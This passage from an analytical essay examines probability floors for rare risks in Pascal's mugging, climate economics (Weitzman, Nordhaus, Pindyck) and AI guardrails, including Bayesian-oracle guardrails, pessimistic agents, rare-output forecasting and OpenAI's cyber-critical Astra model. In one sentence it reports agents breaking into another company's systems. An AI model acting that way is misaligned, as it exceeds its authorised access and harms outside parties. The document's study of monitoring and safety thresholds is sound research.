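| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |

If the floor *f* is at least as high as the ignoring level *t*, the system never ignores anything, because every stored probability is at least *t*. A mugger can then exploit the floor as if *t* did not exist. Nuclear analysts have seen something similar. Their floor for combinations of operator errors stops the software from discarding many accidents that would otherwise fall below its cut-off.

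If *f* is below *t*, clipping has practically no immediate effect on choice. It raises only probabilities below *f*, which the system would have ignored anyway. The small amount of probability it takes from other outcomes matters only if it pushes one of them below *t*, which is unlikely when the list is short. A residual term, however, can raise a probability above *t*. If *t* is one in a million, adding one in 10 million to a calculated 0.95 in a million gives 1.05 in a million, which the system would take into account.

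The system can still learn about outcomes at the floor. If it gives a one-in-a-billion chance that the drunk man can predict coin tosses, ten correct guesses are enough to raise that chance above one in a million, where it starts to affect decisions. In general, the evidence must favour an outcome at the floor by a factor of about *t*/*f* before that outcome affects decisions. Lowering *f* to one in a trillion would mean twenty correct guesses were needed instead of ten. Designers can use this ratio to choose between floors, whereas Cromwell's rule gives them no reason to prefer one over another.

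To be able to reconsider an ignored outcome when new evidence arrives, the system has to store the probabilities separately from the figures it uses in decisions. If it replaced a probability of one in a billion with zero, no later evidence could raise it. The system also cannot apply the floor to the decision figures after discounting them, because that would raise the figure for every ignored outcome to *f* and let those outcomes influence the choice.

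Separating belief from action doesn't answer the objections to discounting itself. The system may still ignore small risks that add up, and a trader may still be able to exploit its violations of Independence. A mugger could also try to provide enough evidence to raise a claim's probability above *t*.

Looking for evidence is itself an action that the system must decide whether to take. If the only reason to run a test is a danger with a stored probability below *t*, the system will assign the test no value and will not run it. It can then learn about the danger only from evidence that arrives anyway, unless its designers require it to monitor certain dangers regardless of their probability. The evidence must also arrive before the harm. If the first sign that a collider was dangerous would be the destruction of the Earth, a floor below *t* would never change the decision to switch it on.

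## Climate catastrophe: expected losses that rest on the worst outcomes

Climate catastrophe still counts in a decision that ignores probabilities below one in a million, because some estimates of its probability are far higher. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) put the chance of eventual warming of more than 20°C at roughly 1 per cent. He also showed, in a result he called the dismal theorem, that still worse and less likely outcomes can make the expected loss infinite, even without a floor on their probability.

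### Why the tail stays fat

Climate sensitivity is the long-run warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gave a likely range of 2 to 4.5°C and said it could not exclude much higher values. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies and inferred a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 10°C. Because thawing soils could release more greenhouse gases, he raised these temperatures to 10 and 20°C while keeping the same probabilities, and he called the resulting estimates "unbelievably crude".

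The theorem does not depend on these figures. Let *C* be future consumption after climate damage, as a fraction of today's, and let *Y* = ln *C*. Suppose *Y* has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation *s*. If *s* is known, the distribution has a thin tail, meaning the probability of extreme values falls at least exponentially.

But economists must estimate *s* from limited evidence. Weitzman treats the findings of *n* studies as *n* observations of *Y*, and starts with a prior for *s* proportional to 1/*s*ᵏ. When *s* is large, each observation multiplies the weight on *s* by roughly 1/*s*, so after *n* observations the weight falls as 1/*s*ⁿ⁺ᵏ. More studies make the weight fall faster, but it never falls exponentially.

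Averaging the normal distribution over all the possible values of *s* gives a Student-t distribution, whose density is proportional to

[1 + (*y* − μ)²/(*nv*)]^(−(*n*+*k*)/2),

where *v* is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. Far from the centre, the density falls as a power of the distance, 1/|*y*|ⁿ⁺ᵏ, which makes the tail fat. The two distributions look alike near the middle but differ enormously further out. A normal distribution gives a value more than ten standard units below the centre a probability of about one in 10²³. A Student-t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which is what ten observations give if the mean is unknown too, makes it about one in 560,000.

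### The integral that diverges

Economists usually measure welfare with the function

*U*(*C*) = *C*^(1−η)/(1 − η),

where η is the degree of risk aversion. If η is 2, this is −1/*C*, and the loss compared with today is 1/*C* − 1. Halving consumption costs 1 unit, cutting it by 99 per cent costs 99, and the loss has no limit as consumption approaches zero.

The expected loss therefore depends on the average of 1/*C*, which equals e⁻ʸ. If *s* is known, that average is e^(−μ + *s*²/2), a finite number. If *s* is unknown, the average is

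∫ e⁻ʸ *f*(*y*) d*y*,

where *f* is the Student-t density. As *y* falls, e⁻ʸ grows exponentially while *f*(*y*) shrinks only as a power, so their product eventually grows without limit and the integral is infinite.

With *n* + *k* = 10 and observations close to the mean, the growth starts at about *y* = −10, when consumption is 1/22,000 of today's level. With *n* + *k* = 30, it starts when consumption is about a ten-trillionth of today's level. More evidence moves the problem to outcomes that are harder to take seriously but does not remove it.

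A simpler model shows how the expected loss grows. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) assumes that warming of *T* degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + *T*) of its original level. He compares a power-law distribution, in which the chance of exceeding *T* is (1 + *T*)^(−4/3), with a thin-tailed exponential one, in which it is e^(−*T*/2). Both give about a 10 per cent chance of more than 4.5°C. The table uses both distributions with η = 3, so the loss is ½(1/*C*² − 1), and treats every outcome beyond the cut-off as if it were at the cut-off.

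| Lowest consumption counted | Chance of falling that low (power law) | Expected loss, power law | Expected loss, exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of today's | 12% | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 10% | 4.6% | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 5% | 1.8% | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 31 | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 149 | 6.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0005% | 695 | 6.0 |

With the exponential distribution, outcomes that leave less than 5 per cent of today's consumption add almost nothing. With the power law, moving the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent adds 546 units, all from outcomes with a combined probability of one in 10,000. An analyst who ignored anything less likely than one in 10,000 would get 149, and one who ignored anything below one in a million would get about 1,500.

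### A limit based on the value of life

Weitzman restored a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, *D*, below which society dies. He derived *D* from a quantity like the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people give up money to reduce a small risk of death. He took the value of a statistical life for an individual to be about 100 times annual consumption, so a person would give up 1 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying.

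Let *V* be the equivalent figure for civilisation as a whole. If η is 2,

*D* = 1/(1 + *V*).

The minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption with *V* = 100 and about 0.1 per cent with *V* = 1,000. The loss from falling to the minimum is 1/*D* − 1, which equals *V*, so the choice of *V* sets the largest loss that the calculation can include.

Suppose that a catastrophe of this size has probability *q*. The share of its consumption that society would give up to prevent it, ignoring any discount for the future, is

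*qV*/(1 + *qV*).

In Weitzman's example, *V* = 1,000 and *q* = 0.5 per cent, which gives about 83 per cent. The table shows the results for other values.

| *V* | *q* = 0.5% | *q* = 0.05% | *q* = 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 4.8% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 33% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 83% | 1% |

Only the product of the probability and the largest loss affects the result, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. The last column shows the effect of setting a floor of one in a million on the probability of collapse. This floor would justify giving up 0.1 per cent of consumption if *V* is 1,000, but 50 per cent if *V* is a million.

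Nobody can observe *V* for a civilisation, and Weitzman thought an estimate could at best be right within a factor of ten. Enough data would bring the calculation close to the correct answer for any fixed *V*, but for any fixed amount of data, a large enough *V* makes the value of extra future consumption as high as one likes. This is the formal content of the dismal theorem, and it holds for many starting distributions besides the normal. De Blanc's proofs about universal priors combine unbounded utility with slowly falling probabilities in a similar way.

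### Nordhaus on when the theorem applies

The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions, which many kinds of uncertainty do not meet. A fat tail alone does not make the expected loss infinite. If the chance of consumption falling below *c* is proportional to *c*ᵃ, the expected loss is infinite only if η is at least *a* + 1. Weitzman's tail is fatter than any such tail, because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption.

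In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) estimated how fat the tail might be from changes in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1 per cent of the ten-year periods. His estimates of *a* ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, and he used 3 as a round figure. With that value, the expected loss would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which he considered higher than the risk aversion people normally show.

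This evidence is weaker for the worst cases. For falls of more than 70 per cent, he estimated *a* at about 2.4, which lowers the threshold for η to 3.4. Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range for η, so an infinite expected loss remains possible. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia. A country whose economy collapses while others prosper can receive aid, but that aid would not be available in a worldwide collapse.

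Nordhaus also thought the utility function unreasonable near zero consumption. It implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that would otherwise reduce consumption to zero, even if the chance of impact were 10^(−1,000,000). As in Pascal's mugging, a tiny probability of an extreme outcome would justify a large payment, although here no one has made a threat.

Nordhaus also proposed an upper limit on climate sensitivity itself. In a 400,000-year Antarctic ice core record, carbon dioxide and temperature rise together. Warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation should overstate how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus used it to suggest cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C. If damage at that temperature would still leave some consumption, the expected loss is finite.

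He also pointed out that the theorem contains no policy. If no available policy could prevent the very worst outcomes, they would add the same expected loss to every option and cancel when the options are compared, as an equal residual term would. They cancel only if the expected losses are finite.

### Thin tails and other measures of welfare

Pindyck accepted that the tail might be fat but thought the difference between fat and thin tails mattered less than Weitzman claimed. He thought the benefit of an extra unit of consumption should become very large as consumption nears zero, but not infinite. If that benefit has a limit, a thin tail can justify more action than a fat one. This happens in the first two rows of the table of expected losses, because the thin-tailed exponential distribution gives more probability to moderate warming. It gives a 22 per cent chance of at least 3°C, compared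 with 16 per cent under the power law.

The thin-tailed distribution gives the larger expected loss if harm stops growing before warming reaches nearly 10°C. If harm keeps growing beyond that, the power law gives the larger loss. The difference is a factor of 25 if harm stops growing only when consumption falls to 0.1 per cent of today's level. Pindyck's argument is therefore strongest for someone who thinks losing 90 per cent of consumption is about as bad as losing 99.9 per cent.

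A thin-tailed distribution does not necessarily justify strong action either. In *Uncertain Outcomes and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2012) fitted thin-tailed distributions to published studies and found that society's willingness to pay to limit warming was generally below 2 per cent. He considered this consistent with moderate cuts in emissions.

He also objected to assessing one catastrophe at a time. If twelve possible catastrophes each seemed to justify spending 10 per cent of national income, society would have to spend 120 per cent. Society therefore has to spend less on each one, even if its probability was estimated correctly.

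*On welfare frameworks and catastrophic climate risks* (Millner, 2013) uses ideas from population ethics to propose a welfare measure that gives catastrophes less weight. A simpler change shows how much the loss depends on the measure chosen. If the loss depends on 1/(*C* + *b*) instead of 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, it stays finite even when consumption is zero. The largest possible loss is then about 99 if *b* is 0.01 and 999 if *b* is 0.001. So *b* has the same role as Weitzman's minimum, and data on ordinary changes in income provide little evidence about which value is right.

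### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, agreed that real expected losses are finite and that economists can easily change the model to reflect this. He objected that the answer then depends on which change they make. Weitzman (2011) repeated that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to their mathematical form.

He was not satisfied with a limit on climate sensitivity, because the damage at high temperatures is also unknown. Economists choose functions that fit the estimated damage from 2 or 3°C of warming and extend them to temperatures that no society has experienced. Functions that give similar estimates at low temperatures can give very different estimates at high temperatures.

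Nordhaus had also criticised Weitzman for averaging the upper limits of different studies, since combining independent evidence should narrow the range. Weitzman replied that most of the studies used different models and were not repeated measurements from the same one. He would still find a 2 per cent chance disturbing, even if the correction reduced it from 5 per cent.

He then considered a policy-maker who gives equal weight to experts who believe in fat tails and experts who believe in thin ones. With a cut-off at 0.1 per cent of today's consumption, the expected losses in the earlier table are 149 for fat tails and 6 for thin tails. Their average is about 77, which is 13 times the thin-tailed figure. The same reasoning supports adding a residual term to a collider's calculated risk.

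Critics also hoped that governments could wait for better evidence and then change course, but Weitzman doubted they would have time. About 35 per cent of any carbon dioxide added to the atmosphere remains after 100 years, and about 20 per cent after 1,000 years. This persistence weakens the case for waiting, but does not establish how much to spend now.

### What a narrower range leaves open

The IPCC's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C and gave a very likely range of 2–5°C. If the probability outside each range is split evenly above and below it, there is about a 17 per cent chance of more than 4°C and a 5 per cent chance of more than 5°C. Weitzman had earlier estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 7°C, without counting the effect of thawing soils.

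The new ranges make the near part of the tail thinner but do not show how the last 5 per cent is distributed, because both a power law and an exponential can pass through the two points.

| Climate sensitivity above | Power law | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 17% | 17% |
| 5°C | 5% | 5% |
| 10°C | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 20°C | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 2 billion |

A floor of one in a million would raise the exponential figure for 20°C almost two-thousandfold and leave the power-law figure unchanged. At 10°C the floor would change neither figure, although the two differ by a factor of ten.

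The choice of loss makes an even larger difference at that temperature. According to Pindyck, Nordhaus's economic model projects that 10°C of warming would reduce consumption by 19 per cent, while Pindyck's simple formula gives 91 per cent. With η = 2, the loss is 0.23 units under Nordhaus's model and 10 units under Pindyck's formula, more than 40 times as large.

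## AI systems: guardrails and safety thresholds for rare harms

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that takes actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. Some researchers propose controlling agents with a guardrail, an automated check that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds an action threshold. Nobody reviews the estimate before the guardrail acts on it, so a badly chosen probability floor affects the agent's behaviour immediately.

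*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a role for "Scientist AI", a system designed to model the world and estimate probabilities. Near-zero probabilities are a problem for this system because an estimate that depends on a premise of probability zero, such as an endless run of heads, is undefined. The proposed guardrail can therefore reject any query whose premise falls below a small probability threshold. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that can allow an action, block it, or hold it when the evidence is weak or risk has built up over several steps.

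### A committee of theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, examine how a guardrail can limit a risk when it is unknown which theory of the world is true. If one of the theories under consideration is true, a guardrail that uses the highest estimate of harm among them never underestimates the risk. But some theories are much less plausible than others, so the guardrail also has to account for each theory's posterior probability.

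Suppose four theories remain for some action.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 in 10 million | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B | 9% | 1 in a million | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| C | 0.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| D | 0.1% | 1 in 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The ordinary estimate is the sum of the last column, about 1 in 2,000. Bengio and colleagues' first method chooses the theory with the largest product, D, and uses its harm probability of one half. They prove that, with enough independent observations from an unchanging source, this figure is at least as high as the true probability. The theorem does not give the number of observations required.

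Their second method also works when the data are not independent. It ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and those above it. The guardrail uses the highest harm probability among those kept. In the example, α = 0.05 keeps A and B and gives a harm probability of one in a million. Lowering α to 0.005 adds C and gives one in 1,000, and lowering it to 0.0005 adds D and gives one half. With α = 0.05, the estimate is meant to be cautious but is about 500 times lower than the ordinary average, because it leaves out D.

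The guarantee for this method is that if

α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is never below the true probability of harm. The proof uses the fact that 1 divided by the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average as data arrive. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. Otherwise the true theory's probability stays above δ times its prior, which is enough to keep it on the list.

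Both results, like Cromwell's rule, require the true theory to have a prior above zero, but they also depend on the size of that prior. For 99 per cent confidence, a prior of one in 1,000 requires α to be below one in 100,000, and a prior of one in a million requires it to be below one in 100 million. The lower the true theory's prior, the larger the number of unlikely theories the guardrail must include, and any one of them can block an action.

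### Exploding slot machines

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten slot machines. Each machine has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its present features that are on a hidden list. The agent knows each machine's features but has to learn the list from the rewards it receives. If a single reward exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the machines with the highest average rewards are also the most likely to explode. Each game lasts up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 games.

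With α close to 0, the second guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the ordinary average. The first guardrail was about as cautious as the second with a low α, although the game does not meet the conditions of the first guardrail's theorem.

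The guarantee applies only at the most cautious settings, where α is small. There are 1,024 possible lists, all equally probable at the start, so 95 per cent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. At that level the guardrail initially includes every list, and estimates each machine's risk from the list that makes it most likely to explode. When α is above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. In practice the estimates were too high much more often than the theorem guaranteed, but mainly for the safer actions. When the true harm probability was one half, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low.

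A guardrail with access to the true list also allowed many explosions when the threshold was 0.1. If every action had exactly a 0.1 risk of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one within 25 turns would be 93 per cent. A threshold for single actions therefore needs to account for how many actions the agent will take.

### Pessimism about events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, earlier applied similar reasoning to the agent itself. Their agent selects its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until they cover a fraction β of the total probability, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the plan with the best result under the worst of these models. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

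The main safety result covers events that have never happened, including disasters the designers did not foresee. For any such event *E*, Cohen and Hutter imagine a twin of the true model that matches it until *E* happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until *E* happens, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true model, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its starting value, *c*. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the twin, any action that causes *E* has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent prefers another action or asks the mentor.

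If *w* is the prior probability of the true model, the chance that the agent ever causes *E* for the first time without the mentor choosing the action is at most

(1 − β)/(*cw*).

With *c* = 1/1,000 and *w* = 1/100, β must be at least 99.99999 per cent to keep this chance below 1 per cent. The ratio *c* works like a minimum probability of disaster that a clean record cannot lower, unlike the upper bound on a bank's default rate, which falls with every year without a default. The method also requires a way to detect *E* with limited computing power, and the agent's models must include the twin.

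Cohen and Hutter prove that, despite this caution, the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. However, they have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. A mentor who does not recognise a danger can also cause the disaster that the agent would have avoided.

### When the floor is above the threshold

A probability floor can conflict with a guardrail's threshold, just as it can with a safety standard for aircraft. If the guardrail raises low estimates to a floor above its threshold, it blocks every action. Raising them to a floor below the threshold doesn't change any decisions.

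Suppose the threshold is one in a million. A developer tests the agent on a random sample of actions from the work it will do, observes no harm, and sets the floor at the 95 per cent upper bound from the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Upper bound | Bound divided by threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 | Every action blocked |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | About 1 | Borderline |
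| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 0.3 | Floor blocks nothing |

After 10,000 tests, the guardrail blocks an action even if its calculated risk is one in a trillion. After 10 million tests, the floor has no effect. This would be true even if the agent had caused harm in four of those 10 million tests, because the bound would still be 9.2 in 10 million. A bound of 3 in 10 million is compatible with 300 harmful actions per billion.

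The bound applies to the average action, so using it as a floor for every action assigns the same minimum risk to reading a file as to deleting a database. A guardrail is supposed to distinguish between such actions. Using the bound this way also assumes that the tests resemble later use, which may not be true if an attacker looks for unusual inputs or the agent learns to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

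If the guardrail also applies the floor to doing nothing, it allows no option. Exempting inaction lets the agent stop, which is harmless for a program that drafts letters but perhaps not for one that controls a cooling system. In the slot-machine experiment, the game ended when the guardrail rejected every action. Cohen and Hutter's agent instead asks its mentor. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, notes that a guardrail can satisfy a statistical safety guarantee by blocking every action, so the guarantee alone does not show that the agent is useful.

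A guardrail can avoid some of this by comparing the risk of acting with the risk of not acting. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) analyses a predictor that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by more than a set amount. Its theorems limit the probability that training produces a predictor whose use raises the log-odds of harm beyond a system-wide threshold. The theorems assume that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and the paper notes that an agent would need a different cautious default.

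A probability floor can make a guardrail less cautious if the guardrail limits how much releasing an answer raises the log-odds of harm. Suppose the chance of harm is one in a billion if the predictor withholds the answer and one in a million if it releases the answer. The log-odds rise by 6.9. If an analyst sets a floor by adding a residual of one in 100,000 to both probabilities, the rise is only 0.1. A guardrail with a limit of 1 would then release an answer it would otherwise have withheld. The residual shrinks the rise because a change in log-odds depends on the ratio of the odds. It would cancel out if the guardrail used the difference between the two probabilities instead.

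### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Few developers can run millions of realistic tests, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate rates that testing would miss. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) build on the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random. A query that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one if someone repeats it a thousand times. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. This gives every query a graded measure of danger, even if testers never see a harmful answer to it.

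Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* exceeds. A result from the statistics of extreme values suggests that, for large *n*,

−ln *Q*(*n*) = *A* × *n*^(−*k*),

where *A* and *k* are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten most dangerous queries in a test and extrapolate. For example, suppose *Q*(100) is e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005 per cent, and *Q*(1,000) is e⁻⁷, or 0.09 per cent. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.7, so the forecast is 0.7 per cent for 10,000 queries and 3 per cent for 100,000.

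Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI developer Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they measured the probability of one particular harmful answer in most experiments.

| Measure | Extreme-value method | Log-normal method |
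|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The log-normal method fits a bell curve to all the queries' danger scores, not just the highest ten. The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72 per cent of the time, but their average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been very inaccurate. If a guardrail's estimate could be too low by a factor of 50, it would have to be below 2 in 100 million to give reasonable confidence that the risk meets a one-in-a-million threshold.

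In a smaller experiment, the researchers repeatedly sampled complete answers and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were right 75 per cent of the time. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and all assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries. Someone who changes their requests after seeing the model's answers would break that assumption.

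### Searching for rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied smaller probabilities in much simpler models. They estimated how often random inputs would make a model choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually not find a single input that produced the token.

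Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws more of the inputs likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the oversampling. If an input is a million times as common in the sample as in normal use, each rare output it produces counts as one millionth. One method changes the probability of each input token separately, while the other searches for combinations of tokens.

The other two methods extrapolate from the model's internal calculations. The first splits the model's final internal state into two parts, treats them as independent, and recombines parts from different inputs. This produces about 4.3 billion artificial combinations from 65,536 inputs. The second fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

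Both importance-sampling methods did better than recombination, which did better than the bell curve, and the bell curve was barely better than always giving the same number. But importance sampling has to find an input that produces the rare output, and that may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

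They scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with

*p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a penalty of 1.4. For estimates a hundred times too low or too high, the penalties are 94 and 3.6. Like the logarithmic score, this score is proper, but it penalises underestimates of rare events much more heavily. It is undefined for an estimate of zero, which the methods often gave. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate *x* with *ax*ᶜ + *b*, choosing the constants to minimise the penalty. The constant *b* is a probability floor fitted to data, but fitting it requires known true probabilities, which a developer would not have for a real disaster.

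Their results cover single tokens from models with one to four layers, not the long sequences of actions that make agents dangerous. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers, drawing them from a version of the model altered to be less safe. This method can estimate harmful-output probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5 per cent chance of including a harmful output. That probability of one in 10,000 is still a hundred times the threshold in the earlier example.

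### "Cannot rule out"

Developers' main safety decisions are about whole models and rarely use probabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by their dangerous capabilities. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

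OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules before it had settled the question. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, and puts the overhead of its monitoring system at roughly 20 per cent of the computing being monitored. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but that followed a separate incident in which its agents broke into another company's systems.

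The phrase "cannot rule out" resembles a probability floor because it stops decision-makers from treating an unproven capability as absent, but it sets no minimum probability. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent an expected loss of $10 billion if the model is Critical. They are worth buying if the probability that it is Critical is above 1 per cent. "Cannot rule out" could describe a probability of 0.1, 5 or 60 per cent, so it does not settle whether to buy them.

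Taken literally, the phrase would apply to every capable model, since no finite set of tests can rule out a hidden ability. But OpenAI had rated an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical, so it must have considered some level of doubt acceptable. In this respect the rule resembles an upper confidence bound more than a fixed floor, because better evidence can bring a model below the limit. Astra's strong test results prompted the decision, whereas in some nuclear inspections the floor alone moved a finding into a more serious category.

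On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. This supports the earlier precaution, but one case is not enough to estimate how often such precautions would be unnecessary. OpenAI also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release, again without giving a figure.

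### For and against numerical limits

Most developers use capability thresholds like this one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines them as levels at which access to a model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this approach with aviation's limit on the risk itself, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

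Supporters of numerical limits want thresholds that outsiders can check. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) objects that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which refers to help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for thresholds based on measurable probabilities and connected to harms, but acknowledges that there are no widely agreed criteria for when a risk becomes intolerable.

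A numerical limit could also account for dangers missing from a list of scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, which covers only catastrophes for which the developer can identify a causal pathway and a scenario to simulate. That rule gives no weight to dangers nobody has imagined, whereas a residual term for unknown causes would give them some.

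The main argument against numerical probability thresholds is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that estimates for rare or new catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions or have very wide uncertainty, although it still aims to speed the adoption of risk thresholds. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds and agreeing on them before testing begins, so that experts do not argue about the standard after seeing the results.

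Methods from other industries may not transfer easily to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a possible system in which regulators compare a developer's risk estimate with a limit set in advance. But nuclear and aviation safety start with designs that must withstand specified accidents, then add probability estimates. An AI system has no separate components, like pumps or valves, that engineers can test one at a time.

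*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a middle course for misuse, with thresholds based on expected harm. Analysts would describe scenarios, subtract the harm expected without AI, and use test scores to estimate how much a model adds. An allowance for unknown causes would cancel out if it were the same with and without AI. The result depends on the baseline, and developers choose different ones. If each new model may add one unit of risk to whatever is already available, ten releases can add ten units without any exceeding the limit.

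The proposal also requires enough evidence to estimate the added harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical limit. A regulator who set one anyway would face the same problem as with the guardrail, because a limit far below what the evidence can establish would exclude every model unless the regulator accepted a developer's assumptions in place of data.
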